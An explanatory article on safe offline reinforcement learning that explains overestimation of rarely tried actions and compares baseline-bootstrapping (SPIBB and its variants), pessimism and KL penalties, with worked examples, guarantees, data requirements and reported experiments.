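# Falling back on a trusted baseline policy where training data is sparse

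## What does it mean to fall back on a baseline where data is sparse?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards of earlier actions. Many applications already have a policy, or way of acting, that works tolerably well, such as a treatment protocol, a hand-written dialogue system, or the current version of a language model. The task is then to improve on it using records of past decisions. These records contain a great deal about what the existing policy usually does and almost nothing about what it seldom does, so a learning algorithm can overestimate the value of a rarely tried action that happened to turn out well. Falling back on a baseline means changing the existing behaviour where the records are plentiful and staying at or near it where they are sparse.

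### States, actions and policies

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: a set of states (such as a patient's condition), a set of actions (such as the drugs a doctor can prescribe), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

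A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. If no reward exceeds 1, the total at this γ cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 20. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

An algorithm that can keep acting will correct many of its mistakes about rare actions by trying them, getting poor rewards and lowering its estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't try anything and has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give crop management and clinical tests as cases where an outcome may take years to assess,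 so a bad new policy can do damage for a long time before anyone replaces it. The baseline policy is the one already in use, which the learner may fall back on and which usually produced the data. An action's count in a given state is the number of times the action appears in the dataset for that state.

Language models fit the same scheme, with one step instead of many. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action, so a language model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible response. Many training methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, with no next state to plan for and no future reward to discount. The reward usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences between pieces of text (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,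 2025). The baseline is the reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Counts are much less useful here, because a model hardly ever writes the same long response twice. Instead, data is sparse for a response when few of the comparisons used to train the reward model resemble it.

### One decision with three actions

A single decision is enough to show the problem. There is one state and no future, so γ = 0, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The baseline has made the decision 100 times, with these results:

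| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Observed mean reward | True mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.18 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The learner has every column except the last. On average the baseline earns 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.68 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.526. The best policy would always take B and earn 0.68.

The simplest learner, a plug-in estimator, treats the observed means as the true ones and picks the action with the highest mean. It therefore always picks C, which has an estimated reward of 1.00, but it earns 0.20, less than half of what the baseline earned. The data were good enough to support a real improvement, since the estimate for B is almost exactly right, but the learner chose C because of two lucky trials out of 100 records.

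A record like C's can easily arise by chance in a large problem. Suppose C gives a reward of 1 one time in five and nothing otherwise. The probability that two tries both give a reward is then 0.04. But a realistic problem has many states, and each may have its own rarely tried action. With fifty actions like C, each tried twice, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 87%.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

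C's estimate is unbiased, since it would average the correct value, 0.20, over many repetitions of the data collection. The error comes from choosing C because its estimate is the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest noisy estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favors options with large positive errors as well as options that are good.

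In an illustration by Smith and Winkler, reprinted in the EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is also 0.85. With thirty such options, it is about 2.04. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

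*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep whichever change measures best. If the candidates are scored on fresh data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by (1 − h²) × σ × κ. Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. With three equally good candidates, h² is 0 and κ is 0.85, so the result matches Smith and Winkler's figure when σ is 1. The paper also considers a single change with no competitors. If the change does harm of size e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the change sometimes passes a "keep it if it looks positive" test, and when it does, the measurement is too high by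 1.53e on average.

These calculations give every option the same noise, but in a dataset collected by a baseline, the noise differs between options. The standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries. If C's reward is 1 or 0, as above, its standard error is about 0.28 after two tries and would be 0.045 after eighty. Rarely tried actions therefore produce most of the extreme estimates, both high and low, and taking the maximum selects the high ones.

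More data of the same kind does not fix this. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, where each observed reward has noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains one record of the worse action, and all the other records are of the better one. Choosing the action with the higher observed mean loses at least 0.075 on average however large the dataset grows, because the single record of the worse action stays just as noisy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a more extreme example, in which one action has a mean reward of 0.99 and 10,000 trials, while 999 others each have a mean of 0.01 and one trial. At least one of the bad actions almost certainly gave a reward of 1 on its only trial, so the learner nearly always prefers it to the good one.

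Buckman and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why overestimates do so much more damage than underestimates. Write f for the true value of an option and f̂ for its estimate. The loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most

(smallest value, over all options, of: best true value − f̂) + (largest value, over all options, of: f̂ − f).

The first part is small as long as one good option has a reasonably accurate estimate, but the second is small only if no option is badly overestimated. In the three-action example, the first part is 0.68 − 1.00 = −0.32 and the second is C's overestimate of 0.80, so the bound is 0.48, exactly the loss from taking C instead of B. If both of C's trials had given zero reward, its estimate would have been 0.20 too low, and the learner would have taken B and lost nothing.

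In a problem with many states, a learner has to compare a very large number of whole policies. Laroche and colleagues ran experiments on a grid of 25 cells with four moves per cell, which allows 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about a thousand trillion. Their plain learner sometimes produced very bad policies even from very large datasets. They attribute this to moves the baseline makes so rarely that the dataset contains only one or two examples of them. The learner bases its plan on whatever happened in those few examples, which they describe as taking advantage of "chimaeras".

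*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) attributes the traditional form of the problem to using the same data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another makes the evaluation less biased, but it helps little with an action like C, which has only two trials. Splitting them leaves one trial for choosing and one for evaluating, and a single trial is weak evidence for either.

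### Three remedies

The learner needs a reason not to take C that does not depend on knowing C's true reward. The following sections compare three ways to provide one.

- Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, copies the baseline's probability for any action whose count falls below a threshold and optimises over the others.
- Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, larger where the count is lower, and then takes the action with the highest remaining value.
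- The KL penalty, common in language model training, subtracts from the reward a charge for moving the model's response probabilities away from those of the reference model.

Only SPIBB literally falls back on the baseline. Pessimism does not need a baseline, but it tends to stay near the policy that produced the data because the data contains many examples of that policy's usual actions. The KL penalty depends on the baseline and not on the data, so it penalizes a given departure from the baseline equally whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

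For each method, we ask what counts as poor coverage (too little data on an action to rely on), what the method guarantees and how much data that guarantee requires, and what happens if the baseline itself is wrong.

### No worse, nearly best, harmless

Guarantees in this field are easy to misread, because "safe" covers several different promises.

One guarantee is that the new policy will be no worse than the baseline, within a margin ζ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states this as value(new) ≥ value(baseline) − ζ, with probability above 1 − δ. Because of the margin, the new policy need not be an improvement, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In the three-action example, with ζ = 0.05, any policy that earns at least 0.476 qualifies. That includes the unchanged baseline and always taking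 A, which earns 0.50, slightly less than the baseline. The probability is over possible datasets, so with δ = 0.05, up to one dataset in twenty may lead to a policy that falls below the baseline by more than ζ.

A stronger promise is that the new policy will be close to the best possible. Chen and colleagues define this goal for offline learning as value(best) − value(new) ≤ ε, again with high probability. With ε = 0.05, the new policy in the example must have a value of at least 0.63, so it must take B at least 72% of the time. The unchanged baseline fails because its value is 0.154 below the best. Since the baseline cannot beat the best policy, any policy within ε of the best is also at most ε worse than the baseline. The reverse holds only when the baseline was already nearly the best.

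Guaranteeing that a policy is no worse than the baseline requires less from the data than guaranteeing that it is close to the best policy. Records produced by the baseline always contain the baseline's own common actions, but they may contain hardly any of the best policy's. If the baseline had never tried B, no analysis of the 100 records could have established that B was worth 0.68. SPIBB aims for the weaker guarantee, that the policy is no worse than the baseline. The theory of pessimism mostly aims for closeness to the best policy, or to the best one that the data cover. The KL penalty on its own only discourages distance from the reference model, and what this implies for the true reward depends on how good the reward model is.

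Both promises concern average reward, so neither makes a policy harmless. Suppose C is a drug dose that injures some patients, and the baseline prescribes it in 2% of cases. A learner that copies the baseline on C also prescribes it in 2% of cases, and is by construction no worse than the baseline. Or suppose B has a side effect that nobody included in the reward. Then always choosing B is the best possible policy by the definition above, but patients suffer the side effect more than five times as often as before. Laroche and colleagues call safety an "overloaded term" and restrict their use of it to uncertainty about how the environment behaves, leaving aside questions such as whether people can interrupt the system. Buckman and colleagues likewise separate their results on expected reward from guarantees that prevent bad behaviour.

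## How does SPIBB decide when to copy the baseline, and what does it prove?

SPIBB copies the baseline for each state-action pair that appears too few times in the training data. This simple rule builds on earlier work.

### All or nothing, or state by state

An older approach accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user picks a minimum acceptable performance and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. Setting the minimum to the baseline's performance gives the "no worse than the baseline" guarantee. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded trajectories (complete runs) to find one promising candidate, and tests it on the other four fifths. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use. The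 algorithm tests only one candidate because every extra test is another chance of error. Testing two candidates on the same data can raise the error rate to 2δ.

The test uses importance sampling to evaluate a new policy from trajectories the baseline produced. Each trajectory is weighted by how much likelier the new policy is to produce it than the baseline. The weight is a product over all the steps, so it can grow very large. If the new policy takes action B 98% of the time and the baseline took it 18% of the time, a single B has weight 5.4, but ten in a row have a weight of about 23 million. A few unusual trajectories then dominate the estimate, so a reliable lower bound takes a lot of data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the strictest version of the test needed 900 trajectories to find an improvement. Restricting how far the new policy could move from the baseline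 cut this to 400.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, objected to the all-or-nothing choice. A company may have excellent data on common situations and poor data on rare ones, and it would like to change its behaviour only in the common ones. Their method builds a model of the environment from the data, along with a bound on the model's error for each state and action. These bounds define a set of plausible environments. The method then looks for the policy π with the largest advantage over the baseline in the worst plausible environment M:

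maximise over π: the minimum over M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(baseline, M)].

Here ρ(π, M) is the value of π in M from the starting state. Both terms use the same M, which makes the comparison much less conservative. Suppose the baseline has value 0.4 in one plausible environment and 0.6 in another. A test that compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case would reject the baseline itself, since 0.4 is less than 0.6. When both terms use the same M, the baseline scores zero against itself, so the best policy never scores below zero.

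The best policy may have to randomise. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first of two plausible environments and ties with it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin beats the baseline by 1/2 on average in both environments.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. Their practical approximation assumes that the model is accurate for the actions the baseline takes. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, this assumption removes all uncertainty and the method is equivalent to the plain learner.

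SPIBB also borrows an idea from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). In that paper's framework, a learner must either predict to within a set accuracy or answer "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. To learn how often a biased coin lands heads, for example, it can abstain for 185 tosses and then answer with the observed frequency, which is within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. The learner gets a new observation each time it abstains. An offline learner gets no new observations, so in SPIBB it copies the baseline when it doesn't know.

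### The algorithm

Laroche and colleagues' algorithm has five steps.

1. Count how often each action a appears in each state x. Use the same records to compute the average reward and the frequency of each next state. These averages make up the estimated model, M̂.
2. Choose a threshold, N∧. The pairs of state and action with counts below N∧ form the bootstrapped set. ("Bootstrapping" here means leaning on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical method of resampling.)
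3. Starting from any policy that obeys the copying rule, such as the baseline, compute Q(x, a) in M̂ for every pair. This is the estimated value of taking a in x and then following the current policy.
4. In each state, give every bootstrapped action its baseline probability. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions and give the whole sum to the one with the highest Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

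Without the copying, steps 3 to 5 are policy iteration, a textbook method for solving a Markov decision process. Laroche and colleagues prove that the version with copying also converges, and that it finds the policy with the highest value in M̂ among Π_b, the set of all policies that match the baseline on the bootstrapped set. The copying adds almost no computing time.

The repetition matters because the value of an action depends on what the policy does next, including in states where it copies the baseline. Suppose an action leads to a state where a rarely tried action like C has a high estimated value. A plain learner plans to take C every time it reaches that state, while SPIBB plans to take it 2% of the time, so C's overestimate of 0.80 adds only 0.016 to SPIBB's estimate of the state's value.

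A count can be low because the baseline rarely takes the action or rarely reaches the state, and SPIBB treats both cases the same way. In a state that never appears in the data, every action falls below the threshold, so the new policy matches the baseline there.

In the three-action example, A, B and C have counts of 80, 18 and 2. With a threshold of 10, only C is in the bootstrapped set. It keeps its probability of 0.02. The remaining 0.98 goes to B, whose observed mean of 0.70 beats A's 0.50. The true value of this policy is 0.98 × 0.68 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.670, against 0.526 for the baseline and 0.68 for the best policy. Continuing to take C costs about 0.01. Other thresholds give these results:

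| Threshold | Actions copied from the baseline | New probabilities of A, B, C | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | none | 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 |
| 3 to 18 | C | 0, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.670 |
| 19 to 80 | B and C | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.526 |
| 81 or more | all | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.526 |

A threshold that is too low brings back the plain learner's mistake, while one that is too high only loses the improvement. Here a comfortable range of thresholds avoids both problems, but the algorithm cannot find it from the counts alone, and the change from one row to the next is abrupt. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the cutoff with a limit on how far the policy can move from the baseline, which tightens as the count falls.

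### The guarantee

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of SPIBB's policy falls below the baseline's by at most

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N∧) × log(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ)] − [ρ(new policy, M̂) − ρ(baseline, M̂)].

The first term allows for errors in the estimated model, and the second is the new policy's apparent gain in that model. The symbols are as follows.

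- V_max is an upper limit on the size of the total discounted reward, positive or negative.
- γ is the discount factor. The fraction 1/(1 − γ) works as a planning horizon, and the first term grows in proportion to it if V_max stays fixed.
- N∧ is the threshold. Making it four times as large halves the first term.
- |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. They appear because the estimates have to be accurate for all the well-sampled pairs at once. The factor 2^|X| is the number of possible sets of next states, and it comes from bounding the error of a whole probability distribution over next states.
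- δ is the accepted probability of failure. It sits inside the logarithm, so a smaller δ costs little.

The estimated gain is never negative, because the baseline belongs to Π_b and the new policy has the highest estimated value in Π_b. If the estimated gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

Published versions of the formula differ. The main text of Laroche and colleagues' paper puts the logarithm outside the square root, but the appendix puts it inside, as does *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023). The logarithm belongs inside, because the proof takes the whole square root from a standard bound on sampling error. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) also puts it inside but reverses the signs of the estimated gain. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues,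 2022) omits the estimated gain, which gives a slightly weaker but still true statement.

SPIBB's main advance over earlier theory is that the user can choose the threshold N∧ freely. Petrik and colleagues had already bounded the loss of the plain learner, but their bound depends on the largest model error over all states and actions, so a single action tried only twice can make it useless. Laroche and colleagues report that this error would be 2 in all their experiments, the greatest possible distance between two probability distributions under their measure, so the older bound would guarantee nothing. Equivalently, the older result requires every state-action pair to have a count above some number. SPIBB drops this requirement by copying the baseline wherever the count falls short of N∧, and its theorem holds with the corresponding ζ.

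The guarantee still needs more data than the three-action example provides. Take V_max = 1, γ = 0, N∧ = 10 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is log(240) = 5.48, so the first term is 4 × √(0.2 × 5.48) = 4.19. In the estimated model, the new policy is worth 0.706 and the baseline 0.546, a gain of 0.16. The margin ζ is therefore 4.03, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 1. The new policy's true gain is 0.144, but the theorem can't guarantee any improvement from 100 records. Wienhöft and colleagues note that the theoretical threshold is often too large for practical use, so people treat N∧ as a setting to tune.

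### Why the proof works

The proof uses the fact that errors in an action's estimated value cancel when comparing two policies that take the action equally often. In the three-action example, the estimated gain was 0.160 and the true gain was 0.144. The whole difference of 0.016 comes from B, whose estimate was 0.02 too high and whose probability rose by 0.80. C's estimate was 0.80 too high, but C has probability 0.02 under both policies, so its error cancels.

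This is harder to show with many states, because a rare action also affects which states come next. Laroche and colleagues handle this by treating poorly sampled, or bootstrapped, actions as parts of longer compound actions. A compound action begins with a well-sampled action a in state x. In each following state, the baseline makes its usual random choice. If it picks a bootstrapped action, the compound action continues with that action. If it picks a well-sampled one, the compound action ends and the policy chooses again.

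Every policy in Π_b is equivalent to a way of choosing among these compound actions. Each time the baseline took a in x, it produced one sample of the compound action that starts there, so the dataset holds at least N∧ samples of each compound action and no poorly sampled choices remain. This step requires the baseline to have produced the data, because otherwise the stretches between choices would follow some other policy.

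With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated outcomes of all the compound actions are accurate to within ε, the square root in the formula. Errors of this size can change the value of any policy in Π_b by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor of 2 is unnecessary but have not proved it. The gain is the difference between the values of two policies, the new one and the baseline, so the true gain can fall short of the estimated gain by at most 4εV_max/(1 − γ), as the theorem states.

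The same argument works for any other policy in Π_b, so the new policy is also within the same error term of the best policy in Π_b. It may still be far from the best policy overall if that policy often takes actions the baseline rarely tried.

### A variant that may cut rare actions

Copying the baseline on C means continuing to take C even if it went badly both times it was tried. Laroche and colleagues therefore also tested a variant in which the new policy may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but never raise it. In each state, the variant goes through the actions from highest Q to lowest. It gives each bootstrapped action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-sampled action, which gets all the remaining probability.

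Their paper illustrates the difference with one state and four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither version increases the weight on action 4, which looks best but has little data. They differ on action 1, which looks worst but also has little data, because SPIBB keeps taking it and the variant drops it. In the three-action example, both versions produce the same policy because C looks excellent. If both tries of C had given no reward, the variant would have dropped C and reached the best possible value, 0.68.

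The variant loses the safety proof because its policies no longer match the baseline on the poorly known pairs, so the errors no longer cancel. Suppose the baseline has made a decision 20 times, taking one action 11 times and another 9 times, and the threshold is 10. If the second action is better but did worse by chance, SPIBB leaves its probability at 45%. The variant moves that 45% to the first action, based on an estimate with too few samples to meet the threshold. This mistake can happen in many states of the same problem.

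Scholl and colleagues therefore class the variant as a heuristic. Yet in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments it did better than the version with the proof and was even safer. They attribute this to the baseline being better than random. An action that a sensible policy rarely takes is usually a poor one, so removing it tends to help. They note that the variant may be the worse choice if the new policy will itself collect data for another round of training, because an action it has dropped will never be properly tested.

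### The gridworld experiment

The main test of SPIBB used the 25-cell grid on which the plain learner sometimes failed so badly. The task is to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a value of 0.6, about the same as reaching the goal in ten steps. The baseline has a value of 0.4, equivalent to about eighteen steps.

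In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues used the baseline to generate datasets of between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy on each dataset with each algorithm, and measured how well the policy did in the true environment. They report the mean over all runs and the mean of the worst 1% of runs. The second number matters more here because an algorithm can improve on the baseline on average and still occasionally produce a disastrous policy.

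The plain learner did this. Its mean was above the baseline's, but it stayed well below the best policy's performance and did not rise steadily with more data. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The version with the proof did slightly worse, dipping just below the baseline only at low thresholds with datasets of 10 trajectories. Raising the threshold to 20 made both versions more cautious, but they still came close to the best policy on large datasets.

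The closest competitor was reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), which lowers the reward of rarely tried actions. It tied with the variant for the best mean performance, but some of its runs on small datasets were catastrophic, and it worked well only near one setting of its penalty. The method of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but improved less. Robust MDP, which plans for the worst plausible environment, did worse than the plain learner.

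In this comparison, the method of Thomas and colleagues reached its best compromise between mean performance and safety at δ = 0.9, a confidence of only 10%. The safety tests that come with RaMDP and robust MDP failed every time, so the results are for versions without them. SPIBB's guarantee was also too loose to be useful, since with N∧ = 10 and δ = 0.05 the first term of ζ on this grid is about 180, while no policy can earn more than 1. The experiment is good evidence that copying the baseline at low counts prevents disasters on this kind of problem, but it doesn't show whether the theorem's margin is close to the truth.

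### Data from another policy, and an unknown baseline

The proof requires that the baseline collected the data. To see how much this matters in practice, Laroche and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiment with data from a policy that moves at random. SPIBB still copied the original baseline where counts were low. Both versions of SPIBB again clearly beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 trajectories or fewer.

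The plain learner was now safe with 100 or more trajectories, and its performance no longer rose and fell as data was added. This supports the explanation that its earlier severe failures came from actions the baseline seldom took, because a random policy tries every action about equally often in the states it visits. The version of SPIBB with the proof now did slightly better than the variant. This fits Laroche and colleagues' account of why the variant works, since a low count under a random policy doesn't suggest that an action is bad.

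SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities to copy them, but nobody can write those down when the baseline is a group of doctors or farmers. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from the same dataset instead. It proves that the resulting policy is still a safe improvement over the true baseline. In the paper's experiments, this policy did almost as well as one computed with the true probabilities. In the three-action example, using estimates would make no difference because the observed frequencies happen to equal the baseline's probabilities.

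### Counting when no state repeats

Counts are useless if the learner never sees the same state twice, which is usual with continuous quantities such as position and speed. Laroche and colleagues instead use a pseudo-count, which gives partial credit for similar states. For a given state and action, they go through every record of that action and add up similarity scores between 0 and 1. The score shrinks as the distance between the recorded state and the given state grows.

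The pseudo-count depends heavily on how similarity is defined. Laroche and colleagues define it as 1 − d, where d is the distance, with negative values set to zero. *SPIBB-DQN*, a short paper by Laroche and Tachet des Combes on what looks like the same experiment, gives 1 − 5d. Ten records of an action at a distance of 0.3 add up to a pseudo-count of 7 under the first formula and 0 under the second. A threshold of 8 therefore has no fixed meaning until the scale is chosen. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and real counts, so it does not cover this case.

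The pseudo-counts let them combine SPIBB with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to output Q(x, a). A DQN trains toward a target for each recorded step: the reward received, plus γ times the value of the next state. The plain version takes that value to be the highest Q of any action there. SPIBB-DQN replaces it with

SPIBB computes the value of a state as (the sum of baseline probability × Q over the bootstrapped actions) + (the baseline's total probability for the other actions) × (the highest Q among those other actions).

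If the next state were like the one in the three-action example, the plain target would use C's value of 1.00. The SPIBB target would use 0.02 × 1.00 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.706, which is close to the 0.68 that the best policy actually earns. Laroche and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite, these targets lead to the same values as the counting algorithm.

They tried this on a simulated helicopter that starts in one corner of a square with a random velocity and has to leave the square near the opposite corner. Its nine actions are combinations of forward, backward or no thrust in two directions. Random noise disturbs its position and velocity. Leaving close to the target earns up to 10, while leaving far from it or going too fast can earn −1. The baseline was a DQN trained by flying the helicopter. They stopped its training early and added some randomness to its choices.

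The experiment included 300 runs for each combination of threshold and dataset size (10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 recorded steps), with 15 policies trained on each of 20 datasets. Plain DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of its runs scored −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean at every threshold from 1 upward. At thresholds of 8 and above, it also beat the baseline on the worst 10% of runs.

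Plain DQN did poorly partly because it was unstable. On one dataset of 10,000 steps, it produced very different policies depending only on the random seed. This happened even though DQN scored better on that dataset than usual, with a mean of 1.7 compared with −0.5 over all 20 datasets of that size. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on the same dataset with a threshold of 4 or more.

They also varied the noise while keeping the same baseline. With less noise, the baseline did better, which left SPIBB-DQN less room to improve on it. With more noise, no policy could aim well at the target, but SPIBB-DQN still safely improved on the baseline.

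Laroche and Tachet des Combes report a similar result on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. They made it harder by replacing half of all actions with random ones. The baseline scored about 78, plain DQN 33, and SPIBB-DQN more than 90. On a third task, swinging up a pendulum, the improvement was marginal.

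## How much data do count-based guarantees need, and can they be loosened?

SPIBB's theorem gives a margin ζ, the most the new policy should lose against the baseline, for any threshold N∧. A user who starts from an acceptable margin can solve the same formula for the threshold. The estimated gain is unknown before training, so Wienhöft and colleagues set it to zero, its lowest possible value, and obtain

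N∧ = [32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)] × log(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ).

### One hundred million records per action

The worked example has four actions, values of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.95, a margin of 0.1 and a confidence of 90% (δ = 0.1). The calculation below is for 100 states.

- The first factor is 32 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 1.28 million.
- The logarithm is log(8,000) + 100 × log 2 = 9.0 + 69.3 = 78.3.
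- The product is about 100 million.

This count applies to each state-action pair that SPIBB may change, so the whole dataset has to be much larger. If the baseline spends 1% of its time in a state and takes some action there half the time, it needs 20 billion steps to record that action 100 million times. For an action it takes there 2% of the time, it needs 500 billion steps.

Most of the logarithm, 69.3 out of 78.3, comes from the term 2^|X|, which Wienhöft and colleagues shrank.

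### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no steps

The term comes from a factor of 2^k in the bound on the model's error, where k is the number of possible outcomes of an action. Without further knowledge, an action might lead to any state, so k has to be |X|. The required count depends on the logarithm of 2^|X|, which is proportional to |X|, so it grows linearly with the number of states.

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce k to 2 by rewriting the problem so that every action has at most two possible results. In the gridworld of the previous section, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, to the left or right with probability 0.10 each, and backwards with probability 0.05. The rewritten version reaches the same four outcomes in three steps:

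1. The move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75.
2. If not, it goes left with probability 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.
3. If not, it goes right with probability 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, and otherwise backwards.

The probability of going backwards is still 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.33 = 0.05. The second and third steps take place in auxiliary states with no choice of action, no reward and no extra discounting, so every policy keeps its value. Each record of a backward move also becomes three records, which together contain no more information than the original.

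The factor 2^k is now 4, however many states there are, but the bound also has to cover the auxiliary states, which can raise the number of states to |X|²|A|. That number appears only inside the logarithm, which becomes log(8 |X|² |A|² / δ), so the required count now grows logarithmically with the number of states. For 100 states, it is 1.28 million × 16.4, or about 21 million.

A second version tightens this further. It treats each yes-or-no step as a coin toss and takes the range of plausible probabilities from the beta distribution, which describes what a series of tosses implies about a coin. This assumes that all probabilities were equally likely before the data came in. With the other settings unchanged, the three formulas give these counts per state-action pair, in millions:

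| States | Standard | Two-successor | Two-successor with beta distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 8,890 | 33 | 27 |

Wienhöft and colleagues say the first two already differ by a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5 there and reach 10 at around 250 states. With four actions, the standard formula is better only for problems with six states or fewer.

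The improvement is large for big problems, but it doesn't make the guarantee usable. Wienhöft and colleagues say that a problem with 100 states still requires over 10 million samples per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

### What a threshold of 20 guarantees

The thresholds people use in practice are millions of times smaller. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 5, 10 and 20, and Scholl and colleagues chose 10 for one benchmark and 7 for another.

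At a threshold of 20, the theorem bounds the error of the estimated model in the 100-state example at √(2/20 × 78.3) = 2.8. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the bound would hold even for a model made up without any data. The margin is then 80 × 2.8 = 224, although no policy can lose more than 2. For the margin to fall below 2, each pair would need about 250,000 records under the standard formula and 52,000 under the two-successor one.

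Researchers therefore treat the threshold as a tuning parameter, trying several values and keeping one that works well. Scholl and colleagues chose theirs by a grid search in simulated environments, where they could measure each policy's true performance. A hospital that has only a dataset can't do this. It can borrow a threshold that worked on similar problems, but then its evidence for safety comes from those earlier experiments, not from the theorem.

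The experiments of Wienhöft and colleagues have the same limitation. They picked a threshold for standard SPIBB, computed its margin, and looked up the lower thresholds that give the same margin under their new bounds. They then ran the same algorithm 1,000 times with each threshold at each dataset size. On the gridworld, the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The saving is real, but the margin shared by all the thresholds is far too wide to guarantee anything.

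### A budget for changes in each state

Soft-SPIBB, the method of Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces the hard threshold with a budget ε in every state and charges the learner for each change according to how uncertain the action is:

the sum over actions of e(x, a) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε.

The weight e(x, a) on changes to an action's probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the action's count, so it is twice as large for an action with a quarter of the data. Ordinary SPIBB is a special case in which the weight is infinite for counts below the threshold and too small to matter for counts above it.

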